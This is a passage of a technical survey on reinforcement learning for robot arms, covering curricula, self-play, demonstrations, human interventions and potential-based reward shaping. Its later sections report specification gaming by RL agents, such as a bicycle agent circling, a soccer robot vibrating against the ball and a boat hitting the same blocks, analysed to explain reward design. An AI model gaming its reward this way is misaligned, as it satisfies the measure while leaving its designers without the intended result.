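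"Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents" used the same band as the reverse curriculum, so a goal was suitable if the current policy reached it in 10–90% of attempts. Any lower limit up to 25% and any upper limit from 75% gave much the same result. Intermediate success rates also help methods such as GRPO that compare attempts in groups, because with binary rewards a group needs both a success and a failure to provide a learning signal. With eight attempts at a goal, 99% of groups contain both if the success rate is 50%, but only 57% do if it is 10% or 90%.

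In each round, the policy practises on 200 proposed goals and 100 old ones. The program labels each goal as suitable or unsuitable based on the policy's results. A *discriminator* network learns to recognise suitable goals from these labels, and the goal generator learns to produce goals that the discriminator classifies as suitable. To avoid starting with goals too hard for the policy to reach, the researchers first trained the generator to produce goals similar to places that the untrained policy had reached by accident.

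A simulated four-legged robot in a maze learned faster this way than with random goals or the other methods Florensa and colleagues tried, even though only about a fifth of the practice goals were in the band. The advantage over random goals grew in a test where most of the goal space was physically out of reach. That could matter for an arm whose goals include object heights and angles, since many random combinations would be impossible. But they tested only the four-legged robot and a simple moving point, not an arm.

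### One policy that sets goals for another

In *asymmetric self-play*, one policy sets a goal by carrying it out, and a second policy has to match it. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, called the two policies Alice and Bob. Alice acts for a while and then stops. In a resettable environment, Bob returns to Alice's starting state and has to reach the state where Alice stopped. In a reversible one, Bob starts from where Alice stopped and has to get back. If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards are

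- Bob: −c × t_B
- Alice: c × max(0, t_B − t_A),

where c is a scaling constant. If Bob fails, t_B counts as all the time that Alice left unused. With a limit of 100 steps, Alice earns 80c for a 10-step task that Bob fails, but only 20c for a 40-step one. The best-paid task is therefore the quickest one that Bob can't yet do, which should be just beyond Bob's current ability.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues argued that in a small deterministic world, Bob can travel between any two states in the fewest possible steps if neither policy can improve its reward while the other stays fixed. They ran experiments with mazes, a car in a valley, a swimming worm and the video game StarCraft.

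#### Self-play with a robot arm

OpenAI applied the idea to manipulation four years later. Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, had Alice move objects around a table with a simulated arm. The final arrangement became Bob's goal, and Bob started from the same initial arrangement as Alice. They also simplified Alice's reward so that it no longer depended on time:

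| Alice's goal | Bob's result | Alice's reward | Bob's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing moved, or an object fell off the table | No attempt | 0 | None |
| Valid | Success | 1 | 5, plus 1 per object in place |
| Valid | Failure | 6 | 1 per object in place |
| Valid, but outside the permitted area | Success | −2 | 5, plus 1 per object in place |
| Valid, but outside the permitted area | Failure | 3 | 1 per object in place |

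Bob loses the point for an object if that object moves away again. The permitted area is the space that the gripper can reach and the camera can see. The 3-point penalty discourages goals outside this area, but Alice still gains by placing an object out of view if that raises Bob's failure rate by more than 60 percentage points.

Bob learned to push, flip, pick up and stack one or two blocks without practising on the test tasks. An agent trained directly on a mixture of those tasks made no progress. Hand-made curricula also proved hard to design, despite considerable effort. When the distance to the goal was gradually increased, the arm learned only to push and flip a single block. It learned nothing when more lifting and stacking goals were gradually added, and combining all the hand-made curricula still didn't get it to pick up or stack blocks.

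However, Alice's choice of goals was not enough by itself, and Bob failed every test task without also learning from Alice's demonstrations. Each goal comes with a demonstration, since Alice has just achieved it. Whenever Bob failed to reach a goal, the researchers trained Bob to copy Alice's actions for it, a technique known as *behaviour cloning*. They left out goals that Bob had reached, because Alice may have taken a clumsy route to them.

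A larger version, with up to ten objects of varied shapes, could set a table and solve some simple puzzles. It had trouble with rolling balls and with towers of more than three blocks. Training each policy took 256 GPUs. All the experiments were in simulation, where resetting the table for Bob is easy.

### Learning from demonstrations

If a person can do the task, the engineer can record the solution instead of waiting for a second policy to find one. Nair and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations of block stacking in virtual reality and used them to train a simulated Fetch arm with DDPG and HER. They combined four techniques:

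- A second replay buffer holds the demonstrations, and every training batch includes 128 transitions from it alongside 1,024 from the arm's own practice.
- An extra training term pulls the policy towards the demonstrator's actions.
- A *Q-filter* switches that term off wherever the critic gives the policy's own action a value at least as high as the demonstrator's, so the policy can become better than its teacher.
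- In some runs, episodes also start from random points in the demonstrations.

The first block is already in place, so a tower of three requires two moves. The agent receives the sparse reward only for a complete tower, while the step reward increases with each block on target.

| Tower and reward | Demonstrations | Demonstrations and start states | Cloning only | HER only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
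| 2 blocks, sparse | 99% | 97% | 65% | 0% |
| 3 blocks, sparse | 99% | 89% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 blocks, sparse | 1% | 54% | – | – |
| 4 blocks, step | 91% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 blocks, step | 49% | 50% | – | – |
| 6 blocks, step | 4% | 32% | – | – |

Starting from demonstration states helped with the tallest towers but made the policy worse at short ones. Nair and colleagues suggest that an arm trained with a step reward learns to stop early, because after placing a few blocks it can lose reward by knocking one over. Starting near the top would counter this by giving the arm regular experience of the higher reward. They suggest that such starts also give too much weight to late stages and make the critic's values unrealistically high, which would explain the worse results on short towers. The results for tall towers are less certain because they come from two training runs each for four and five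 blocks and a single run for six.

The order of training mattered too. Cloning the demonstrations first and then switching to reinforcement learning was no better than cloning alone. Cloning had trained the policy but not the critic, so following the critic's estimates destroyed the policy's skill almost immediately.

The demonstrations didn't have to be good. Only 7 of the 100 for the sliding task reached the target, but HER could relabel the others. *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Criteria Hindsight Experience Replay* (2019) later solved a similar set of sparse-reward stacking tasks without demonstrations.

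### A person who takes over

Demonstrations recorded in advance can't cover every mistake the robot will make, but a person watching the training can step in when one happens. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system that trains physical robots with such interventions.

The engineer first collects about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier supplies a sparse reward. Next, a person records 20–30 demonstrations. During training, that person can temporarily take control with a 3D mouse whenever the robot gets stuck or into trouble. The system keeps one store of demonstrations and another of the robot's own practice, adds the person's corrections to both, and draws half of each training batch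 from each. The person intervenes often at first and less as the robot improves.

On seven assembly tasks, including inserting a memory card and fitting the panels of an IKEA shelf, the robots reached 100% success after 1 to 2.5 hours of training per task. Policies that only imitated a similar amount of human data succeeded 26% to 95% of the time and took at least about twice as long on most tasks. HIL-SERL needed far less practice than the 53 simulated hours used to train each of the 2018 Fetch policies. The tasks aren't equivalent, but the difference shows why much of the later work on real robots has built on HIL-SERL.

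#### When a rescue looks like a success

Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly making long interventions that end in success, especially early in training, because they make the critic's value estimates too high. Suppose the robot jams a connector at a bad angle and a person spends 20 steps freeing and inserting it. With a reward of 1 for success and a discount factor of 0.98, the recorded data give the jammed state a value of about 0.67. If the robot could recover without help only 5% of the time, the true value would be closer to 0.03. The critic may then overvalue actions that jam the connector. Luo and colleagues found that it worked better to make brief, specific corrections and let the robot explore the rest of the time.

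Several methods address this problem. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) argues that treating all steps of a rescued episode alike gives credit to the wrong ones, and uses the interventions to identify poor stretches and reassign credit there. *ReF-HIL* (2026) shapes the critic around the actions that the person chose. *GAINS* (2026) points out that real human interventions are often late, inconsistent or noisy, and aims to learn from them anyway.

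#### Reducing the human work

HIL-SERL also requires a person's attention throughout training. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied when people had to step in, such as when a robot was about to hit an obstacle, and used those situations to design automatic interventions. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learned agent decides when to take over, what to do and when to hand back control, with a person available as a backup.

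Other successors begin with a policy that already has some skill. According to *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026), the 2025 method ConRFT fine-tunes a VLA model by combining behaviour cloning with Q-learning. ConRFT keeps the cloning term throughout practice, which *GAINS* says makes it more dependent on good demonstrations. *Res-HIL* (2026) leaves an imitation policy unchanged and trains a second policy to correct its actions. This avoids the failure Nair and colleagues saw, where reinforcement learning erased what the robot had learned by imitation.

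### How curricula go wrong

#### Starts that don't connect

Some start states are useless because the task can't be finished from them, such as when a brick has already fallen on the floor, and others are missing because the program never generates them. *Adaptive Curriculum Generation from Demonstrations for Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Control* (2019) notes that random actions are unlikely to find difficult states, so it works backwards along recorded demonstrations instead. In *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021) add that each round's start states may be a biased sample, which can make the policy overfit or slow the curriculum's expansion. To counter this, they train several policies in parallel and periodically swap the policies' critics.

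Starts taken from a few demonstrations have the opposite weakness, as they cover only a narrow path. *Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demonstration Efficiency* (2024) addresses this with two curricula. The first moves the starts backwards along the demonstrations. Once the policy can solve the task from those starts, the second widens their range.

#### Forgotten goals

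A network that practises only long pushes can lose the ability to make short ones. Both 2017 curricula by Florensa and colleagues therefore drew a third of each round's practice from earlier rounds. The goal generator's memory also excluded any goal too close to one already stored, so it didn't fill up with near-copies. To guard against forgetting in self-play, Plappert and colleagues had Alice and Bob face old versions of each other in 20% of games.

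#### Goal setters that exploit their own reward

Alice's reward depends on how difficult a task is for Bob, but the designer wants Bob to learn a wide range of tasks. Sukhbaatar and colleagues acknowledge that a policy trained this way will look for the single hardest task instead of many hard ones. In their swimming experiment, Alice came to favour one direction, so Bob mostly learned to swim that way. This is specification gaming by the goal setter, and it would not show up in Bob's reward.

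Alice can also stop learning. When Florensa and colleagues tested self-play for choosing start states, Bob sometimes improved faster than Alice. Bob could then return from Alice's usual places more quickly than Alice could reach them, so t_B − t_A was negative and Alice received zero reward and no signal for finding anything harder. They illustrated this with an artificial Bob whose ability jumped suddenly. Sukhbaatar and colleagues replied that such a jump is unlikely in practice. That is a fair objection to the illustration, but Florensa and colleagues had also seen Alice get stuck in an ordinary maze with a Bob that was learning normally.

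OpenAI's version pays Alice whenever Bob fails, however long Alice took, which removes this particular trap. It still doesn't reward variety.

#### Success on the wrong goals

When a curriculum keeps its goals in the 10–90% success band, the practice success rate is a poor measure of skill. It can stay around 50% throughout training while the arm progresses from nudging a block to stacking it. The practice rate can also overstate how well the arm will do on the job. If an arm succeeds at 95% of short pushes and 10% of long ones, and 90% of practice goals are short, its practice success rate is 86.5%. On a job with equal numbers of each, its success rate would be 52.5%.

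The policy therefore needs a separate test, without help, on the starts and goals it will face in use. Nair and colleagues turned off resets to demonstration states during evaluation, and Plappert and colleagues tested on tasks that neither policy had trained on. If a person rescues an episode, it should not count as the robot's success.

Even a separate test can be easier than it sounds. Florensa and colleagues generated the test starts for their reverse curriculum by taking long random walks from the finished state. The ring was already on the peg in 14% of the resulting starts, and the key was already somewhere in the keyhole in 22%. Starts that random actions rarely reach were presumably rare in both training and the test.

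### What each method requires

| Method | What the engineer has to provide | Where the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Starts along a successful path | A controller or person able to do at least part of the task | Simulated arm |
| Reverse curriculum | One finished state, resets to any state and a reversible task | Simulated arm |
| Goal generation | Goals written as numbers, and a success test that works for all of them | Simulated walking robot and moving point |
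| Self-play | A second policy, resets or a reversible task, and rules for valid goals | Simulated arm |
| Recorded demonstrations | About 100 recordings that include the actions | Simulated arm |
| Human takeovers | A success classifier, 20–30 demonstrations and a person present during training | Physical arms |

If the engineer has a simulator and a few recorded successes, starting episodes from states along those recordings is a sensible first choice. It needs no extra network, and the engineer can see how far back the arm can start and still succeed. Self-play makes more sense when the arm has to handle a wide range of arrangements and computing power is plentiful. On a physical robot, demonstrations and brief human takeovers are best supported by evidence, though a pretrained policy that already succeeds in 5% or more of its attempts may need neither.

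The success test still defines when the task is finished. Demonstrations steer the arm towards the intended method at first, but reinforcement learning can replace that method, as happened with pushcut. A reverse curriculum lacks that initial guidance. If the success test accepts a ring lying beside the peg, the arm can learn to drop it there, however carefully the engineer chose the start states.

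## Adding a shaped reward without changing the best policy

Unlike relabelled goals, easier start states and demonstrations, a bonus for partial progress changes the reward function and can make unwanted behaviour score best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding rewards of one particular form never changes which policies are best. Robot learning researchers now use this form widely, but they can easily break one of its conditions by accident. Even when the conditions hold, the arm may not learn the best policy.

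### Two ways to reward progress

Suppose a block is 20 cm from its target and an arm can move it 10 cm per step. An obvious bonus gives one point for every centimetre the block moves closer, with no penalty when it moves away. A two-way bonus also subtracts one point for every centimetre it moves away. The table shows the total for each bonus over a 50-step episode, without discounting.

| Behaviour | Progress-only bonus | Two-way bonus |
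|---|---|---|
| Leaves the block alone | 0 | 0 |
| Pushes it to the target in two steps and stops | 20 | 20 |
| Moves it 10 cm away and back, 25 times | 250 | 0 |

The progress-only bonus adds 10 points on every loop. The sparse reward subtracts one point for each of the 50 steps off target, but the looping arm still finishes with 200 points, compared with 19 for the arm that completed the task. Under the two-way bonus, bringing the block back only restores the 10 points lost when the arm moved it away. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in shaped rewards to bonuses that lack this symmetry.

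### The theorem and its proof

The general version of the two-way bonus starts with a *potential*, a function Φ(s) that gives every state a number. The designer can choose any function, but normally gives higher numbers to more promising states. Whenever the arm moves from state s to state s′, it receives its usual reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If Φ is minus the distance to the target and γ is 1, the extra reward is the two-way bonus. The theorem is that a policy is optimal with the extra reward if and only if it is optimal without it.

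The proof consists of adding up F along an episode. With the usual discounting, the total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

The arm gains γΦ(s₁) when it arrives in s₁ and loses exactly the same amount when it leaves. Every intermediate state cancels in this way, so after T steps only the two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the task goes on indefinitely, the potential is bounded, and γ is below 1, then the first of these terms goes to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The policy can't influence the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

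Starting the same sum from any state s and action a shows that the new Q-value is the old one minus Φ(s). The shift is the same for every action in that state, so the best action doesn't change. Klassen (2016) gets the same result in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation, and adds that the shift applies to every policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. Without discounting, the theorem also requires every policy to eventually reach a final state where rewards stop and the potential is zero.

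Ng and colleagues also proved that for any bonus that is not potential-based, there are tasks in which adding it gives a worse policy the highest return. Such a bonus may still do no harm in a particular task, such as a small reward in FetchPush for bringing the gripper near the block, but the designer has to show this from knowledge of the task. A potential-based bonus is safe without that knowledge.

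A goal-conditioned policy needs a potential that depends on the goal as well:

F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g).

The theorem still applies because the goal can count as part of the state, as *D-Shape* (2022) points out. Hindsight relabelling requires recomputing both the success reward and the shaping bonus with the new goal. If only the success reward is recomputed, the record combines a reward for reaching the new goal with a bonus for approaching the old one.

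### Conditions that practice breaks

#### Episodes that end

Robot episodes usually stop at a time limit, so the term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not vanish, and it depends on what the policy did. A policy could push the same block, 20 cm from its target, in two ways. A gentle push always leaves it 6 cm short. A hard push puts it on target after 20 steps one time in ten and otherwise knocks it 60 cm away. The potential is minus the distance in centimetres, and there is no discounting.

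| | Gentle push | Hard push |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | −50 | −47 |
| With shaping, ordinary potential at the end | −36 | −81 |
| With shaping, zero potential at the end | −30 | −27 |

The sparse reward slightly favours the hard push, which at least succeeds sometimes. Ordinary shaping favours the gentle push because it takes the final distance into account. The theorem is supposed to guarantee that shaping preserves the sparse reward's ranking, so the guarantee fails here, even though a designer might well prefer the gentle push.

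Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the remedy is to set the potential to zero in every terminal state, including the last state before a time limit. The final step then cancels everything the potential has added to or subtracted from the reward so far, and both pushes end up with the same total bonus of 20.

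This correction can interfere with learning. With a negative potential, it adds a positive reward to the final step when an episode times out, and that reward is largest when the block is furthest away. In one grid experiment, Müller and Kudenko combined a reward of −1 per step with large negative potentials. In some runs the agent learned the task very quickly, while in others it kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had timed out.

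The right choice also depends on how the algorithm handles the last step. In their 2017 experiments, Andrychowicz and colleagues applied the discount factor of 0.98 to every transition, including the one that ended an episode, so their critic valued the final state as if the task continued. With a critic like that, the sum never ends, and the last step should keep the ordinary potential.

Recent systems treat the end of an episode differently. *Event2Reward* (2026) uses a learned progress score as the potential and sets it to zero in absorbing terminal states. *AtomicRL* (2026) instead sets the shaping reward to zero on final transitions and timeouts. Its last step therefore does not cancel the earlier shaping rewards, so their discounted sum is γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁) − Φ(s₀), and the robot keeps some reward for unfinished work. *AtomicRL* also steadily reduces the weight of the shaping reward over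 training, which should limit this effect.

#### Potentials that change

If the potential comes from a neural network, it may change while the policy is learning. Earlier proofs had excluded this case, but Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the guarantee to potentials that vary over time. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on their result to keep improving its potential throughout training.

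The intermediate terms in the sum cancel only if the robot loses the same amount on leaving a state as it gained on arriving. Suppose the model scores a state at 0.5 when the robot arrives, and an update then raises the score to 0.7. If the program subtracts 0.7 on the next step, the robot loses 0.2 only because the model changed. *AtomicRL* avoids this by storing the earlier value and subtracting that. In a replay buffer, neighbouring transitions may also carry bonuses from different versions of the model. Recomputing the bonuses with the current version each time the algorithm draws a batch would keep them consistent.

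Letting the potential depend on the action is riskier. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), a 2015 method was said to convert any bonus into potential-based form this way, but researchers showed in 2022 that it could change the optimal policy. They proposed instead shrinking the bonus to zero by the end of training.

#### Discounting

With Φ equal to minus the distance d, the agent receives a shaping reward of −γd + d, or (1 − γ)d, on every step that the block stays still. At 20 cm and γ = 0.98, that is 0.4 points per step, and the reward is larger when the block is further away.

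This doesn't change the ranking of policies, although it looks like a loophole. Moving the block 10 cm away gives a shaping reward of −9.4 and bringing it back gives 10.4, for a discounted total of 0.79. Leaving the block alone for two steps gives the same total. Over an endless episode, idling gives a discounted total of 20, which is −Φ(s₀), the same amount that every other policy gets from shaping.

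The individual rewards can still mislead a learner that has seen only a few of them. Müller and Kudenko show that with a negative potential, small steps backwards earn a positive bonus. In this example, the arm can push the block up to 0.4 cm the wrong way and still gain. A positive potential can instead penalize small steps forward. If a robot's progress score rises from 0 to 1 in a hundred equal steps, with γ = 0.98, then from about halfway every step forward earns a negative bonus, because 0.01 of progress no longer makes up for the discount. Müller and Kudenko propose a potential that grows exponentially, so that the smallest correctly rewarded step is the same size however far along the robot is.

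#### Potentials from images

*Rewarding DINO* (2026) adds an image-based potential to a binary success reward and warns that the guarantee of an unchanged best policy does not apply, because the model scores a partial camera view rather than the state. This may be too cautious, since the intermediate potentials cancel whatever they measure, provided that the program adds and subtracts the same values. In practice, the critic is more likely to be the problem. If the policy and critic don't receive the images that the reward model scores, the bonus may act like noise in their training.

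Engineers can catch many of these errors by adding up the discounted bonuses from a recorded episode and comparing the total with γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), using zero for the final potential if the algorithm treats the episode as over. If the two differ, some part of the bonus is not potential-based.

### Shaping as a head start

If the extra reward changes no rankings, it can only help by improving the learning process. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two tabular Q-learning agents, one that receives the bonus and one that doesn't but starts with Q-values higher by Φ(s). Given the same experience, both make identical updates at every step. They also choose actions with the same probabilities, as long as those probabilities depend only on the differences between Q-values in a state, which is true of nearly all common rules.

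Potential-based shaping therefore amounts to giving the agent initial guesses about how good each state is. The proof is by induction. If the two agents' value tables have changed by the same amount so far, the shaping bonus in one agent's next update exactly matches the difference in starting values in the other's, so the next change is also equal. The result covers several related algorithms, but not neural networks, whose initial values an engineer can't easily set state by state.

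Koenig and Simmons showed that starting values strongly affect exploration, so the unit of distance matters even though it doesn't change the best policy. The block at 20 cm is two pushes from its target, so its true value under the −1 and 0 reward is −1. In centimetres, the potential is −20, which is far too low. An agent that starts with this value will repeat the first push that brings the block closer and try other actions only at random. In metres, the potential is −0.2, which is slightly too high, so the estimated value of each action falls once the agent tries it, and the agent moves on to the next.

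Müller and Kudenko showed how fragile the benefit of shaping is by testing the best possible potential, the true value of each state. With this potential, the shaped reward is exactly 0 for every optimal action and negative for every other action. On a 25-by-25 grid, an agent whose Q-values started at 0 learned quickly, but with starting values of −1 or 1, it had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. They recommend shifting the potential by a constant to match the starting values, except in terminal states, where it must remain zero.

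The size of the potentials also matters. If success earns 1 and the state just before it has a potential of 1.5, the final step earns 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, while waiting there earns −0.03 per step at γ = 0.98. Finishing is still the best choice in the long run, but when the agent first succeeds, it gets a lower immediate reward than it would have for waiting. For a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, Müller and Kudenko conclude that the potentials should span a range of no more than 1.

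### The 2017 test on the Fetch arm

Andrychowicz and colleagues tried replacing the sparse reward on their three Fetch tasks with rewards of the form

r = λ × (distance before)ᵖ − (distance after)ᵖ,

where the distance is from the object to its target, λ is either 0 or 1, and p is an exponent. With λ = 0, the arm pays for the remaining distance at every step. With λ = 1, it earns the reduction in distance. They tested DDPG with and without HER, and neither solved any of the tasks with any of these rewards, although HER had succeeded on all three with the sparse one.

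The rewards with λ = 1 are close to potential-based, lacking only the factor γ. Under the theorem, adding a potential-based reward to another reward preserves the other reward's ranking of policies. Here the distance reward replaced the success test, so there was no other ranking to preserve. In an endless task, a potential-based reward used alone gives every policy the same return. Omitting γ creates a weak preference for keeping the object near the target, which gives the arm little to learn from.

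Andrychowicz and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. The rewards measured something quite different from success, which only required the object to be within a certain radius of the goal at the end of the episode. They also punished clumsy handling, such as moving the box the wrong way, which discouraged exploration. In some experiments the arm learned not to touch the box at all.

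The best of the rewards they tried was minus the squared distance between the object and its target, which at first favors avoiding the object. If a box is 20 cm from its target and an untrained arm knocks it 5 cm in a random direction, the squared distance rises on average from 400 to 425 cm². Some knocks move the box closer, but on average the arm gets a higher reward by leaving it alone, and then it gets no practice at pushing.

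Rescaling the rewards, capping large distances and adding a term to draw the gripper towards the object also failed. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the shaped rewards only with DDPG, so the failure may be partly due to that algorithm and its settings. They concluded only that simple distance rewards, written without knowledge of the task, don't work well. They accept that a good shaped reward exists for every problem, but suspect that finding it is sometimes about as hard as programming the movement by hand.

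### Local optima

A distance reward can also stop an arm from improving after it has learned to push. If a low wall stands between the block and its target, the arm has to push the block round the end of the wall, which at first increases the distance. An arm that presses the block against the wall, 4 cm from the target, scores better than one that has got halfway round and is 12 cm away. Pressing the block against the wall is a *local optimum*. Any small change to this behaviour lowers the score, so training stops improving it, even though getting the block to the target would score highest.

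Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, proposed a remedy called Sibling Rivalry. The agent makes two attempts from the same start at the same goal, and each attempt treats the other's end point as a place to avoid. An attempt earns 1 if it succeeds. Otherwise its reward is

min(0, distance to the other attempt's end point − distance to the goal).

When both attempts end against the wall, 4 cm and 5 cm from the target and 1 cm apart, they earn −3 and −4. If one ends at the wall and the other halfway round it, 13 cm from the first, both earn 0. The policy therefore earns less when both attempts end in the trap than when one explores. The algorithm also leaves the closer attempt out of the update unless it succeeded or ended within a set distance of the other, because the closer attempts end where an ordinary distance reward would have led the policy. As successes become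 common, the reward turns back into the sparse one.

In a two-dimensional maze, PPO with Sibling Rivalry reached the goal in all five runs, HER reached it in one, and PPO with a plain distance reward never reached it. Results were similar in a maze for a simulated four-legged robot, although HER reached the goal in three of five runs.

Trott and colleagues also found a problem similar to the untouched box. Their agent had to copy a pattern by switching cells on a 13-by-13 grid, and the distance to the goal was the number of wrong cells. The task required no detour, but random switching usually made the pattern worse, so the agent soon learned never to switch anything. In a Minecraft building task, an agent trained with a plain distance reward learned within about 1,000 episodes to stop placing blocks. Sibling Rivalry solved both problems, and agents trained with HER also learned the grid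 task quickly.

The method needs pairs of complete attempts with the same start and goal, which are easy to collect in simulation but tedious to collect on a real table. In the hardest mazes, it worked only with a carefully chosen inclusion distance. None of the tests involved a robot arm.

Another approach is to measure distance in actions. *State Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) learns to estimate the smallest number of actions between two states and uses minus that number as the potential. If the estimate is accurate, this removes the trap, because a block pressed against the wall counts as far from its target when the arm would need many actions to bring it round.

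Long manipulation tasks can also suffer from what *Beyond Pixels* (2026) calls potential collapse. A robot that drops an object at the last moment loses nearly all of its potential in one step, even though it is very close to success. The paper proposes recording which milestones the robot has reached and defining part of the potential on that record, so that a late slip does not erase the earlier credit. The theorem still applies to the bonus because the record becomes part of the state.

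### Robo-Dopamine

Most current work replaces the hand-written distance with a learned estimate of how much of the task the robot has completed. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) presents such a system and gives as much attention to the shaping formula as to the model.

Their reward model is a vision-language model trained on 35 million samples from about 3,400 hours of robot and human video. Given images from before and after a movement, plus images of the start and the finished task, it estimates the change in progress as a fraction. Gains are divided by the progress that remained, so going from 0.6 to 0.8 is a change of 0.5, and losses are divided by the progress already made. Scaling changes this way keeps the running total between 0 and 1. To stop errors from building up, the system averages the total with two direct estimates, one from the start image and one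 from the finished image. A single human demonstration adapts the model to a new task.

The average serves as the potential, and the full reward is

r = r_gold + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where r_gold is 1 if Φ(s′) is at least 0.95 and 0 otherwise.

#### The failure it is meant to prevent

A simpler method would pay the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Tan and colleagues show that with discounting the intermediate states no longer cancel. What remains, apart from the starting term, is

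(1 − γ) × [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …],

so the robot earns more by spending time in states with high progress scores. They call this the *semantic trap*, because the robot may settle into a nearly finished state instead of completing the task.

The formula can make a robot stall when finishing the task is risky, even though a finished task has the highest score. For example, a robot might be holding a plug just above its socket, where progress is 0.9. It can hold still or try to insert the plug in one step. Success ends the episode, and a failed attempt drops the plug out of reach, where progress is 0.

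| Reward | Hold still | Try, 80% chance | Try, 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Plain difference only | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Success plus plain difference | 0 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Success plus potential-based term | −0.9 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

With the plain difference, holding still scores higher than even an attempt with an 80% chance of success. Adding a reward for success makes that attempt better than holding still, but not an attempt with a 40% chance. The last row assumes that the potential is zero once the task is complete. Every number in that row is exactly 0.9 below the success-only reward, so attempting the task is always better than holding still.

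#### Results

Tan and colleagues compared their method with reinforcement learning from a sparse reward on ten simulated and eight real tasks, including insertion, folding and assembly. The last two columns show the number of attempts each method needed to reach 80% of its own final success rate.

| Method | Success, simulation | Success, real robot | Attempts, simulation | Attempts, real robot |
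|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating 50 demonstrations | 31.5% | 9.8% | – | – |
| Sparse reward | 79.9% | 68.0% | 560 | 183 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 81.0% | 95.2% | 395 | 150 |

In simulation, shaping reduced the practice needed by about 30% but hardly changed the final result, as the theorem would lead one to expect when the sparse reward already works. The improvement on real robots is much larger, but the reward may not explain all of it, because Robo-Dopamine used a different learning algorithm from ConRFT, the sparse-reward system in that comparison.

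A more direct test changed one part of the system at a time on three real tasks. Without the policy-invariant form, average success fell from 85.0% to 41.3%, as the robots reached good-enough states and stayed there. Skipping the adaptation to the new task reduced success less, to 63.2%. If the altered version also lacked the separate reward for completion, some of the drop to 41.3% may come from that rather than from the missing γ.

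Plain differences are still in use. *Grana* (November 2026) learns from recorded data by adding up discounted changes in predicted progress without the extra factor γ. The trap may matter less if the recordings contain few examples of a robot waiting at a high score, but the formula still rewards such waiting.

Robo-Dopamine's guarantee has two gaps. The proof assumes that episodes never end, but real attempts stop, so an attempt that times out with a score of 0.9 keeps some shaping reward unless the program sets the final potential to zero. The reward for success also comes from the same learned score as the shaping. If the model gives 0.97 to a plug that is only resting on its socket, leaving the plug there counts as success, and potential-based shaping does not correct that mistake.

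## How shaped rewards come to be gamed

A potential-based bonus can't make a worse policy score best, but engineers often write other kinds of bonuses. Robots have exploited some of these in ways that follow from the reward formulas. A robot may be able to collect the same bonus repeatedly. The reward for an intermediate stage may be so large that trying to finish the task isn't worth the risk. Or the reward may depend on something that usually accompanies success but can also happen without it.

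### Bonuses that the robot can collect repeatedly

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, they rewarded the agent for staying upright and for getting closer to the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles.

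This is the progress-only bonus from the earlier block-pushing example, max(0, distance before − distance after). Suppose the goal is 1 km away and the agent rides in a circle with a radius of 20 m. Each lap takes it 40 m closer to the goal and then 40 m back, so at one point per metre it earns 40 points and loses none. After 25 laps it has earned as much as it would by riding all the way to the goal, and it can keep circling. If arriving ends the episode and brings no large reward, the best policy is to ride up to the goal and circle beside it forever. The circle can't be centred on the goal, because the distance would then never change. Circling also keeps the bicycle upright, so it satisfies both parts of the reward.

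The repair is the two-way bonus, written in potential-based form if rewards are discounted.

*Specification Gaming Examples* credits Ng and colleagues with a similar case, in which a soccer robot was rewarded for touching the ball. It learned to go to the ball and vibrate against it to touch it as fast as possible, which suggests that every new contact earned a reward. If each touch earned 0.01 points, a robot touching the ball five times a second would earn 3 points a minute and have little incentive to score a goal worth 1 point.

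Taking the bonus back whenever contact ends would stop the vibration, but the robot would also lose the bonus every time it kicked the ball. A better fix is to reward only the first touch and include in the state whether that touch has happened, so that the robot keeps the bonus when it kicks the ball away.

The same fault appeared in the boat-racing video game Coast Runners. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the agent earned a shaping reward for hitting green blocks placed along the course to guide it around the race. Instead, it went in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Rewarding each block only once would have removed the incentive to circle.

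### Five ways to pay for stacking a brick

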